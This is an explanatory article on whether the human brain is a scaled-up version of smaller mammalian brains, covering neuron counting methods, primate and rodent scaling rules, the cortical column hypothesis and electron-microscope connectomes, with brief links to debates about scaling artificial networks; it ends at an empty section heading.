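# Is the human brain a larger version of a smaller animal's brain? The evidence from neurons and synapses, and its use in arguments about machine intelligence

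## What the question means and the biology it needs

The human brain and the mouse brain are made of much the same kinds of cells, but the human brain has roughly a thousand times as many nerve cells (neurons). Neuroscientists disagree about how much that number explains. In *Silence for thought* (2022), a Max Planck Society announcement of his group's comparison of mouse, monkey and human tissue, Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research asked whether the thousandfold increase is mainly what lets people play chess and write children's books. He thought the increase was not the whole explanation, because his group had also found a difference in how some human neurons connect with each other.

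The dispute is more than a century old. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who did most to establish that the brain consists of separate cells, recalled in his 1917 memoirs that his contemporaries generally thought the difference between a human brain and a cat's or monkey's was "only quantitative". He found this unlikely and "even a little offensive to human dignity", so he looked through the microscope for neurons that only humans have. *The Evolution of the Brain, the Human Nature of Cortical Circuits* (DeFelipe, 2011) retells the episode and lists features of human tissue that enlargement alone would not produce.

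People also use the dispute in arguments about artificial intelligence. If human thought differs from a monkey's mostly because humans have more neurons, then enlarging artificial networks looks more promising than it would if human cells and circuits had special properties. Helmstaedter applied his own finding to AI, saying that none of the main methods of the time used the kind of connections his group had seen.

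### How a signal passes through the cortex

A neuron receives signals on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. Each signal slightly changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. Excitatory signals push the voltage towards the level at which the neuron fires, and inhibitory signals hold it back. When the voltage reaches that level, a brief electrical pulse called an action potential starts near the cell body and runs along the axon, a thin fibre that may end a fraction of a millimetre away or on the other side of the brain. At synapses, the contacts between one neuron and another, the pulse releases a chemical transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and changes the voltage of the next cell.

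A cubic millimetre of human cortex, about the size of a pinhead, holds roughly 27,000 neurons and a billion synapses, according to DeFelipe's article *The anatomical problem posed by brain complexity and size* (2015). That is about 37,000 synapses per neuron.

Most neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells (70 to 80 per cent, according to DeFelipe's 2011 review). They excite other neurons, and their axons carry the cortex's output to other regions. Small protrusions called spines cover their dendrites, and most excitatory synapses sit on spines, so anatomists count spines to estimate how many excitatory inputs a cell receives. Interneurons, the other large group, have axons that stay nearby, and they inhibit the cells they reach. They make up at most about 15 per cent of cortical neurons in the rat and up to 25 per cent in most areas of monkey cortex.

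The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Anatomists usually divide it into six layers, from layer 1 at the surface to layer 6 just above the white matter, which is made up of long axons. The sheet is thin in every mammal. It measures 0.4 millimetres in the pygmy shrew and 4.5 millimetres at its thickest point in humans, so a large brain has a much wider cortex but not a much thicker one.

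Signals from the eyes or the skin reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe the standard route from there. Thalamic axons act on both excitatory cells and interneurons in layer 4. Layer 4 sends the signal up to layers 2 and 3, whose cells exchange signals with those of layer 5. Layer 5 then drives layer 6 and regions beneath the cortex. Layer 3 also sends many axons to other cortical areas. Neuroscientists worked out this route in the visual cortex of the cat, but the motor areas of many species have no layer 4, so it does not apply everywhere. Most studies of human tissue concern layers 2 and 3, which are much thicker in humans than in rodents.

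### Two views and a test

The scaling view holds that the human brain differs from smaller brains mainly in how many neurons it has, not in its parts or wiring rules. The difference view holds that human neurons, synapses or circuits differ from those of smaller-brained animals in ways that help explain human cognition. Lourenço and Bacci (2017) describe both views in *Human-Specific Cortical Synaptic Connections and Their Plasticity*. In the first, complex thought comes from repeating the same computing modules over a larger cortical surface. In the second, unusual cells and synapses also contribute.

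Both views have recent defenders. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, found that cell types, electrical properties and circuits are remarkably consistent across mammals. She noted that dendrites and spine density increase in humans, but also in most other large-brained species. Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, pointed out that the human brain is not the largest, either in absolute terms or relative to the body, and not the most folded. They looked for the source of human cognition in the properties of single neurons instead.

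A working test for sorting such findings is whether a small brain could be turned into the large one by changing only quantities, such as the number of cells, the length of their dendrites, and how quickly their synapses recover after use. The difference is one of degree if those changes are enough, and one of kind if the large brain also needs a new cell type or a new rule for which types connect to which.

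The double bouquet cell is an interneuron whose axon descends through several layers in a tight bundle resembling a horse's tail. DeFelipe reports that these cells are numerous and regularly spaced in monkeys and humans, but apparently absent in rodents. This is a difference of kind between rats and humans, but not between monkeys and humans.

Dendrites are harder to classify. *Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the branching of human and mouse pyramidal cells. The human cells had about twice the total dendritic length, but their first branch points were closer to the cell body. Enlarging a mouse cell uniformly would move those points further out, so a single scale factor cannot produce the human shape, though two or three might. By the test above, this is still a difference of degree, although "a bigger mouse neuron" would be a poor description of the human cell.

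Whether a difference is one of degree or of kind does not determine which view it supports. Tore and colleagues report that certain human synapses recover faster than a rat's. This is a difference of degree, but it would support the difference view if the speed mattered for thought, because the scaling view holds that the number of neurons matters most. A new part is not decisive by itself either. Manatees and dugongs have clumps of cell bodies in layer 6 of the cortex that anatomists have described in no other animals, but these clumps are not evidence of an unusual intellect.

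A change of degree can produce a new ability by crossing a threshold. Suppose a network holds a trace of recent events for a time that grows smoothly with its size, and that following a sentence with another sentence nested inside it takes four seconds of memory. A network that holds the trace for three and a half seconds fails, while a slightly larger one that holds it for four succeeds, so an observer sees a new ability although no new part has appeared. Cajal inferred from language, abstraction and invention that strictly human neurons exist, but that conclusion does not follow if there are thresholds like this. However, the threshold idea can be used to explain almost any ability after the fact, unless someone says beforehand which quantity matters and roughly where the threshold lies.

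### A large rat brain, a large primate brain, or one circuit throughout

"The human brain is just a bigger brain" can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The question can mean whether the human brain is a scaled-up rat brain. This is the boldest version of the idea and the easiest to attack. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, describes how rodents and primates follow different neuronal scaling rules, the power laws that relate brain mass to the number of neurons. Their brains also differ in layers and cell types. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) reports that the primate prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a distinct layer 4 full of small cells, and that macaques have cell types there that researchers have not found in rodents.

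It can also mean that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and none of those findings contradicts that. The same 2024 review finds few differences in kind between human brain anatomy and that of other primates. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions best known for their role in language, have counterparts in other primates.

It can also mean that all cortex repeats one basic circuit. This claim compares areas within a brain as well as species, and it is independent of the others. Human cortex might repeat a single circuit throughout, and that circuit might still contain a cell type that no rat has. Or human cortex might vary from area to area just as a monkey's does, in which case the claim that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain would still hold, even though the claim of a uniform circuit would be false.

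### The uniform circuit hypothesis

The idea owes most to Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University who recorded from the touch-sensitive cortex of cats in the 1950s. When he pushed an electrode straight down through the layers, the neurons he recorded responded to the same kind of stimulus on the same patch of skin. When he moved the electrode sideways, the responses stayed alike for a few tenths of a millimetre and then changed abruptly. He called these vertical groups of neurons columns. In 1978 he proposed that every part of the neocortex works on a common principle, according to The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*. In his view, an area such as motor cortex gets its function from where its inputs come from and where its outputs go, not from anything intrinsically motor about it.

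Mountcastle (1988), in *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex*, restated the general idea that major brain structures consist of replicated circuits, which are similar within a structure and differ between structures. He acknowledged that nobody could define precisely what operation any small area of cortex performs. Without such a definition, nobody could check whether two areas perform the same operation.

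Cell counts seemed to show that the cortex has much the same structure in different mammals. In *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) counted every neuron in narrow strips that ran from the surface of the cortex to the white matter. Each strip was 30 micrometres wide and 25 thick (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). They sampled six areas in mice, rats, cats, macaques and humans, and nearly everywhere they found about 110 neurons per strip. The average was 109 in mouse motor cortex and 102 in human motor cortex. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, where the count was about two and a half times as high.

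A strip of that size covers 0.00075 square millimetres of cortical surface, so 110 neurons per strip means about 147,000 neurons under each square millimetre of the sectioned tissue. If that figure holds in every species, the number of neurons in the cortex is simply

N ≈ 147,000 × A,

where A is the surface area in square millimetres, leaving aside primate visual cortex and the shrinkage of tissue during preparation. A brain would then gain neurons only by gaining surface. Rockel and colleagues drew that conclusion, and suggested that larger brains add more modules of the same design side by side.

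A modular cortex appeals to scientists because, as Swindale put it in *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990), anything learned about one module would apply to the whole cortex. But the counts have not held up well. They were sensitive to the thickness of the slices. Rockel and colleagues counted about 170 neurons per strip in one macaque's visual cortex, instead of 270, before discovering that the slices were 15 micrometres thick, not 25. In 1984 anatomists gained a better method, the disector, which compares neighbouring slices to avoid counting a cut cell twice. DeFelipe cites several groups that used more accurate methods of this sort in rats and cats and could not confirm the constant number.

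Denser sampling also provides evidence against uniformity. Rockel and colleagues took samples from six areas, whereas a later study of the baboon used 141 samples, and the analysis in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* (2012) found that neuron number changes gradually across the cortical sheet. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* (2022) reports that a later count by Carlo and Stevens was similar to the original figure, but concludes that recent work does not support uniformity overall.

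The column also has problems as a universal building block, and Haueis and Margulies, reviewing seven decades of research, find that better methods have not removed them. The smallest proposed columns have no clear edges, since about 90 per cent of synapses link a column's cells to neurons more than 100 micrometres away. Many areas do not respond in columns. In about 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined, the visual cortex lacks the columns that separate left-eye from right-eye input. Primates without such columns seem to see about as well as primates with them.

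A looser idea, the canonical microcircuit, remains. It describes a typical pattern of connections between cell types and layers, without requiring a discrete unit with clear boundaries. In the standard account, the pattern runs from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3, and then to layer 5. Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether the same pattern holds in all mammals.

In his review, DeFelipe accepts that the expansion of the cortex added many microcircuits with a similar basic structure, but he denies that human circuits merely repeat a shared design. Pyramidal cells in different areas of primate cortex differ more than thirtyfold in the number of spines on their lower dendrites. Those in human prefrontal cortex have 72 per cent more spines than those in macaque prefrontal cortex. These figures are hard to reconcile with identical modules, but they are differences of degree. The clearest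 differences of kind he describes, such as the double bouquet cell, are between primates and rodents, so they are evidence against the human brain being a scaled-up rat brain but not against its being a scaled-up primate brain.

### Which animals to compare

A difference between rats and humans could have several explanations. It may exist because humans are primates and rats are not, because a human brain is hundreds of times heavier, or because of the rat's own evolutionary history. Each explanation predicts something about other species.

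| If the rat–human difference is really | then one should find that | Animals to examine |
|---|---|---|
| a human trait | our closest relatives lack it | chimpanzee, bonobo |
| a primate trait | primates with small brains have it too | marmoset, squirrel monkey |
| an effect of brain size | large brains outside the primates have it | elephant, dolphin |
| a peculiarity of the rat | humans resemble most other mammals and the rat does not | cat, opossum |

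Researchers have made, or nearly made, each of these mistakes. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (2013) recounts that anatomists once thought large spindle-shaped neurons were unique to apes and humans, then found similar cells in large-brained species of almost every group of mammals. What had looked like a sign of shared ancestry turned out to go with brain size. The rat is also a poor stand-in for small mammals. *Interspecific diversity in the neuronal composition of the mammalian cortex* (2026) compared eight species and found that the deep layers of the rat's cortex are unusually thick, even for a rodent. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2026) compared mice with opossums, whose ancestors separated from the mouse's early in mammalian evolution, and found features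 of mouse cortex that look like specialisations of the mouse's own lineage.

Adding only a chimpanzee to the comparison can also mislead. DeFelipe describes interneurons that contain tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme for making dopamine and related transmitters. They are abundant in the deep layers of human cortex and absent from the cortex of great apes, but several monkey species have them in the same layers, and rats have a few. The simplest reading is that apes lost them or that humans regained an old trait. A comparison with chimpanzees alone would suggest instead that they first evolved in humans.

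For traits that vary continuously, the better method is to measure many species, plot the trait against size and see whether humans deviate from the trend. Such studies are rare. In *Who's afraid of Homo sapiens?* (2006), Preuss argued that chimpanzees and bonobos are the most informative comparison for human specialisations, while finding out what humans share with other animals takes a broad range of species. He also said the data were missing because the most powerful methods in neuroscience are invasive, and researchers cannot ethically use them on people. Surgery now supplies some living human tissue, but researchers still usually compare it with tissue from mice or rats.

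Comparing brains also requires a more specific measure than "complexity", because different measures of complexity rank the same animals differently. The sperm whale has the heaviest brain, at 9.2 kilograms. The encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body size, puts humans first, but DeFelipe notes that it also ranks capuchin monkeys above chimpanzees and gorillas. Mouse cortex has more neurons per cubic millimetre than human cortex, but human neurons have longer dendrites. The capacity of brain tissue to change doesn't give a single ranking either. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (Pattaro, Ghibaudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that small-brained rodents produce more new neurons in adulthood, whereas large-brained mammals keep more immature neurons in the cortex, which formed before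 birth and can mature years later.

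## What counting neurons shows

According to the scaling view, human thought is mostly due to the number of neurons, but nobody had measured that number for a whole human brain until 2009. Textbooks gave a figure of 100 billion, usually without a reference. In 2007 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues where the figure came from. Most believed it was settled, but none could name a source, as Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalled in *The Human Brain in Numbers*. Counts of separate regions did exist, but adding them up could give a total anywhere from about 75 to 125 billion.

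### Counting by dissolving

Anatomists usually count cells in small volumes spread through slices of tissue and then multiply up to the whole, a method called stereology. This works best where cells have an even density. In a brain the density varies greatly from place to place, so a count of the whole organ needs a very large number of samples. Herculano-Houzel and Lent got round the problem in 2005 by making the tissue uniform before sampling it. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, turns a piece of brain into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float evenly. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, applied it to four human brains:

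1. They soaked each brain in a fixative, which keeps the nuclei intact later on, and cut it into cortex, cerebellum and everything else.
2. They ground each piece in a detergent solution. The detergent breaks up the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole.
3. They stained the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA and shook the liquid until the nuclei had spread evenly.
4. They counted the nuclei in a tiny known volume under a microscope and multiplied by the total volume to get the number of cells.
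5. They added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells, and checked at least 500 nuclei to find what fraction carried it. Multiplying the number of cells by that fraction gave the number of neurons.

Suppose the liquid fills 200 millilitres and a counting chamber of 100 nanolitres (a ten-thousandth of a millilitre) contains 100 nuclei on average. Each millilitre then contains a million nuclei, so the piece of tissue had 200 million cells. If 40 per cent of the nuclei carry NeuN, 80 million of those cells were neurons. Applying this method to a whole human brain took four to six weeks.

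The four brains came from men aged 50 to 71 who had died without neurological disease or cognitive impairment. On average, the brains had 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells. About 69 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up a tenth of the brain's mass. The cortex, with the white matter beneath it, made up 82 per cent of the mass but had only 16.3 billion neurons. The rest of the brain had fewer than a billion.

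The method assumes that every cell ends up in the liquid and has exactly one nucleus, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* states. Grinding may destroy some nuclei, and a few types of neuron lack NeuN, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. The missing NeuN has little effect on the total. Most of the affected neurons lie outside the cortex, and Azevedo and colleagues pointed out that all the cells outside the cortex and cerebellum make up only 5 per cent of the brain's cells. A more serious limitation is that grinding destroys the layers and the connections, so the method cannot show whether two brains have similar circuits.

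### A scaled-up primate, not a scaled-up rat

Once Herculano-Houzel's group had counted neurons in many species, they could ask how brain mass grows with neuron number. The answer differs between groups of animals. In Herculano-Houzel's chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuronal scaling rules for brain mass M and neuron number N are roughly

rodents: M ∝ N^1.5

primates: M ∝ N^1.0

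A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier (the unrounded exponent is slightly above 1.5), while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times heavier. This is because mass per neuron (M/N) hardly changes in primates but grows as the square root of N in rodents, so a rodent brain with a hundred times as many neurons has ten times as much mass per neuron.

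By the rodent rule, a brain of 1.5 kilograms, about the weight of a human one, would have some 12 billion neurons. A rodent brain with 86 billion would have 86/12, or 7.2, times as many, and would therefore weigh

1.5 kg × 7.2^1.5 ≈ 29 kg,

more than three times as much as a sperm whale's brain.

The primate rule gives a much closer estimate. Azevedo and colleagues used the trend from six other primate species to calculate how many neurons each part of the human brain should have, given its mass.

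| Part of the brain | Mass (g) | Neurons expected (billions) | Neurons found (billions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1,508 | 93.8 | 86.1 | −8% |
| Cortex with white matter | 1,233 | 22.4 | 16.3 | −27% |
| Cerebellum | 154 | 77.9 | 69.0 | −11% |
| Everything else | 118 | 0.62 | 0.69 | +11% |

The 27 per cent shortfall of neurons in the human cortex is similar in size to the other primates' deviations from their common trend. If humans had packed extra neurons into the cortex, we would expect an excess.

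The 29-kilogram brain fairly illustrates the rodent rule but exaggerates the contrast with mammals in general. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) pooled rodents with hoofed animals, carnivores, elephants and others, and found an exponent of 1.29 for non-primates, against 1.13 for primates. By their equation, a 1.5-kilogram non-primate brain would have a little under 30 billion neurons, and one with 86 billion would weigh about 6 kilograms. The gap remains wide in the cortex, where the non-primate exponent is 1.58. A non-primate cortex as heavy as the human one would have about 3 billion neurons instead of 16 billion.

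So the counts support the claim that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain and are strong evidence against its being a scaled-up rat brain. But they support the primate claim only for numbers of cells. If some human neurons had new properties or connected to different cells, the total would still fall on the primate line as long as the average amount of tissue per neuron stayed the same.

### How firm the 86 billion is

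Four brains are a small sample for one of the most widely cited numbers in neuroscience. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out what they can establish. Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, reconstructed the four totals from the published summary as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With a standard deviation of 8.1 billion and only four measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is

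86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 73 to 99 billion,

where 3.18 is the multiplier that statisticians use for a sample of four.

He then compared this with the only other total he could find, published by Lent's group in 2013. The group had used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84, also without cognitive impairment, and counted 62 to 72 billion neurons in each brain, with an average of 67 billion and an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals meet only at their ends. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against 1,509, and adjusting for weight in proportion would raise their average count to about 79 billion. But among the five women, the heavier brains did not have more neurons, so Goriely was reluctant to attribute the difference to brain weight. Age and differences in dissection might also contribute, but nobody has measured by how much.

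In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), Lent defended the estimate. He stressed how hard it is to work with human brains after death and how much depends on good cell markers, though he too recommended caution in using neuron counts. Christopher von Bartheld, who studies the history of cell counting, also replied. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a blog post on the exchange, he agreed that no single number fits everyone but thought it reasonable to look for approximate ranges. Variation between people is a good reason to report a range, and it is also why four brains are too few to establish the average, as Goriely had complained.

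A corrected total would probably not change the comparison with rats. Even the women's average of 67 billion is more than five times what the rodent rule gives for a brain of human weight. The primate rule gives about 80 billion for a brain of 1,291 grams, so the women's average is a modest 16 per cent below it. A corrected total would, however, rule out relying on the exact fit, such as the 8 per cent in the table.

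The number of neurons in the cortex is less certain, and it matters more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100 per cent or more. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues put the human cortex at 16 billion neurons, twice as many as in a gorilla or orangutan. If the human average were 10 billion and the ape estimates were right, humans would have about a quarter more cortical neurons than these apes. Goriely hoped that errors of method would affect all species alike, so that comparisons between them would still hold. This is plausible when one laboratory has counted all the animals, but less so when the numbers come from different groups.

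### What changes as the cortex grows

Even among primates, where mass and neuron number rise almost together, large and small cortices differ in more than their number of cells. Rockel and colleagues had thought that the number of neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface was nearly constant. *In the Light of Evolution* reports that it varies at least threefold across primate species, which makes surface area a poor substitute for a neuron count.

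The share of neurons with long connections changes too. Some cortical neurons send an axon into the white matter to reach distant areas, while others connect only locally. Herculano-Houzel's group found that the number with long axons grows as N^0.841, where N is now the number of neurons in the cortex. As a share of all cortical neurons they therefore fall as

N^0.841 / N = N^−0.159.

The share drops to about 69 per cent of its former value with ten times as many neurons, and to about 48 per cent with a hundred times as many. If every neuron kept its full set of connections, the volume of the cortex would have to grow as N^(4/3), so ten times as many neurons would need more than 21 times the volume. Primates avoid most of that growth by keeping more of their connections local.

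Herculano-Houzel compares the result to a small-world network, in which most links are short but a few long ones keep any two points only a few steps apart. The change is one of degree and follows smoothly from size, so it fits the scaling view, but it means that adding neurons changes the network's structure. The claim that a bigger brain is "more of the same" is therefore better supported for the cells than for the connections between regions.

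The mix of cells also differs between mouse and human cortex. In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) identified more than 25,000 cells in mouse cortex and 13,000 in human cortex one by one, without dissolving the tissue. They found 0.6 non-neuronal cells per neuron in the mouse and 2.3 in the human samples. Many of the non-neuronal cells are glia, which support neurons and help regulate their activity, and most of the rest line the blood vessels. The ratios for glia alone were 0.4 and 1.5.

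The comparison is limited because the human tissue came from three people and from a temporal area involved in higher functions, while the mouse tissue came from the area that handles touch on the hind limb. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues did not intend it to support conclusions about evolution or function. In Herculano-Houzel's data the number of non-neuronal cells per gram is about the same in all mammals, and Pinto-Duarte, Bogue and colleagues (2025), in *Conservation of glial density and cell-type ratios within a brain region*, likewise report a stable density of glia across mammals. The higher human ratio therefore does not show that humans evolved additional glia to help them think. The spacing between neurons does vary. Kanari and colleagues give about 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre for mouse temporal cortex and 25,700 for human, so if other cells kept the same density, their number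 per neuron would rise about fivefold. The increase from 0.6 to 2.3 is nearly fourfold, which is reasonably close for samples from different areas.

### Brain size relative to the body

Before these counts, the usual argument for human exceptionality was that humans have large brains for their body size. The encephalization quotient measures this by dividing a species' brain mass by the mass expected for its body size, which researchers calculate from a power law fitted to many species. The human quotient is between 7 and 8 compared with mammals generally, and a little over 3 compared with monkeys and apes.

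Harry Jerison, who developed the measure in the 1970s, reasoned that a body needs a certain amount of brain to run it and that any surplus is free for other uses. Herculano-Houzel objected that the size of the surplus should matter, not its ratio to the rest. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a gorilla's about 500. Even if half of the capuchin's brain and only a tenth of the gorilla's were surplus, the gorilla's surplus would be about twice as large. Gorillas outperform capuchins in comparisons of primate cognition, despite their lower quotient.

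The quotient also depends on which species are included in the fit. When Azevedo and colleagues left out the great apes, the expected brain mass for a 70-kilogram primate was 1,247 grams, so the human brain was only about a fifth heavier than expected. With the apes included, the expected mass was 557 grams, and the human brain was 2.7 times as heavy as expected. They suggested that humans have ordinary brains for their body size and that gorillas and orangutans have oversized bodies. That is possible, but it treats the apes, our closest relatives, as the exception.

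A straight line may be the wrong way to relate brain mass to body mass. On a plot with logarithmic axes, such as the one the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever showed in a 2024 talk, a single power law appears as a straight line. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body mass*, found that the relation across mammals is curved even on these axes, with brain mass rising more and more slowly as bodies get larger. A straight line therefore predicts brains that are too large for the biggest animals, which makes their actual brains look unusually small when they are not. The curve also explains why earlier researchers got different slopes for different groups of mammals. Even after allowing for it, Venditti, Baker and Barton found a uniquely rapid increase in relative brain size in the lineage leading to humans.

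This result is compatible with the cell counts, because humans can have the usual number of neurons per gram of primate brain and still have an unusually large brain for their body size. The neuronal scaling rules do not explain why the brain grew so large, but Herculano-Houzel proposes that cooking provided the extra energy it needed. She estimates that brains of all species use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, which comes to 516 kilocalories a day for a human brain. Going from an orangutan-sized brain to a human one added about 60 billion neurons and 360 kilocalories a day, more than an ape could easily find by foraging.

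### From neuron number to intelligence

Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the human brain explains human ability. She reasons that neurons process information, so more of them should allow more processing. In 2007, Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of cognitive performance across non-human primate species. Brain size in primates is proportional to the number of neurons, so cognitive performance may depend on that number. Humans have the largest brain of any primate and therefore the most neurons.

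The argument is weakest where it moves from brain size to neuron number, because many other things also grow with brain size within primates. These include the number of synapses, the area of the cortex and its energy use, and each would predict performance about as well. To single out neurons, Herculano-Houzel compares animals from different groups. A capybara, a giant rodent, has a heavier brain than a capuchin monkey (75 grams against 52) but fewer neurons, and its behaviour is much less flexible. A cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's. If synapse density is the same in all species, as the few available measurements suggest, the two brains have about the same number of synapses, so that number cannot explain the difference in behaviour. However, she describes the superiority of monkeys over hoofed animals only as "anecdotally evident", and a cow and a chimpanzee differ in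 much besides neuron number.

In her 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel still predicted that the human brain had more neurons than any other animal's. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that an African elephant had 257 billion, three times the human average, so the prediction was wrong for the whole brain. But 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, possibly because of specialised sensation and movement. According to the blog post *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026), from Darwinian Conservatism, the cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number, and the count came from half of one animal's brain.

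Since then the claim has been about neurons in the cortex. This is defensible, because reasoning and planning depend heavily on the cortex. But the revision came after the result, and it fits poorly with Herculano-Houzel's earlier view of the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical neuron, while the elephant has 45. In 2013 she took the steady ratio across most mammals as a sign that the two structures evolved together and share in cognition.

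Whales are harder to reconcile with the revised claim. Stereological studies gave 37.2 billion cortical neurons for the long-finned pilot whale and 43.1 billion for the orca, more than twice the human number. If those counts are right, either cortical neuron number does not determine intelligence or people have badly underestimated how intelligent these animals are. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested an earlier figure of 12.8 billion for the minke whale by dissolving half of one animal's brain, and found only 3.2 billion. They attribute the earlier figure to undersampling, because that study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections.

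Undersampling may not be the full explanation. Small samples make an estimate noisy, but the noise should push it down as often as up, and the older figure was an average over five brains. Uneven density between regions is not enough either, since the densest block in the new study had 4,510 neurons per milligram and the older count implies an average of about 11,300. Sampling mainly from the densest layers could produce an error that large, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues raise this problem with some other whale studies. The new count fits the trend for hoofed mammals, the whales' closest relatives on land, and that trend predicts only about 5 billion neurons for an orca. But nobody has published a reliable count for a toothed whale, the group that includes orcas and dolphins, using the newer method. Herculano-Houzel distrusts a count of 11.8 billion for a short-finned pilot whale because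 the specimen had spent too long in fixative. Her group now has a beluga brain, and a count well above 16 billion would refute her claim.

Birds have small brains, but some have very small, tightly packed neurons. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A large macaw has more neurons in the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex than a macaque does, in a brain about a quarter of the weight. Parrots and crows are among the most capable birds, which is evidence that ability depends more on neuron number than on brain size. Birds also lack a six-layered cortex, which suggests that these abilities don't require one. Behavioural tests are needed to show how closely a parrot's abilities match a monkey's.

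If more neurons meant more ability, the effect might also appear within a species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, an article about inferring the intelligence of extinct animals, calls the evidence for this equivocal. Guppies bred for larger or smaller brains fit the prediction, but laboratory mice do not. Studies of people using indirect measures of neuron number have found a moderate effect, with marked differences between the sexes. The article also calls the evidence ambiguous across primates, the group Herculano-Houzel's argument most depends on.

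The human counts support the same conclusion. In Goriely's data, nine cognitively healthy people had between 62 and 95 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel used skull volumes and the primate rule to estimate 62 billion for *Homo erectus* and 76 to 90 billion for *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals. Some healthy modern people therefore have about as many neurons as the estimate for *Homo erectus*. A defender of the scaling view can answer that such differences are small compared with the threefold gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that neuron number may matter only across gaps of that size. But no living primate has a neuron count between the gorilla's, estimated at 33 billion, and a human's, so nobody can check whether ability rises steadily across that range.

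## What wiring maps show about synapses and circuits

Anatomists compare circuits, which cell counts leave out, by keeping the tissue whole and tracing each neuron's branches through it. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses between them. In mammals, connectomes this detailed cover only small pieces of the brain.

### From a speck of tissue to a connectome

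Axons and dendrites lie too close together for an ordinary light microscope to separate, so researchers use electrons, which have a much shorter wavelength than light. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Her surgeons had to take it out to reach the deeper tissue where her seizures began. The team then worked as follows:

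1. They preserved the tissue quickly, stained it with osmium and other heavy metals so that membranes would show up under the electron beam, and set it in resin.
2. A machine cut the block into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and collected them on tape.
3. An electron microscope photographed every slice with pixels 4 nanometres wide. Stitched together and aligned, the images came to 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.
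4. A neural network started at a point inside one cell and filled outwards until it reached the membrane, then did the same for the next object. It then joined fragments that seemed to belong to the same cell.
5. Other networks located the synapses and classified each as excitatory or inhibitory.
6. People checked a sample of the cells by hand.

The last step matters because the software makes many mistakes. In 104 neurons, proofreaders had to rejoin wrongly separated pieces about 500 times per cell and cut apart wrongly joined ones about 260 times. The software also missed 11 per cent of excitatory synapses and 35 per cent of inhibitory ones. After adjusting for these errors, Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimated that the sample held 102.5 million excitatory and 50.3 million inhibitory synapses.

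Even a perfect map would leave out much of what a circuit does. Electron microscope images of dead tissue show where a synapse is and how big it is, but not how strongly it drives the next cell or when it was last active. Researchers measure those things with electrical recordings from living tissue. The long-range partners are also missing because the slab was only 0.17 millimetres thick, so many axons ran out of it and many of the synapses inside it came from neurons elsewhere.

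### More interneurons, and more synapses between them

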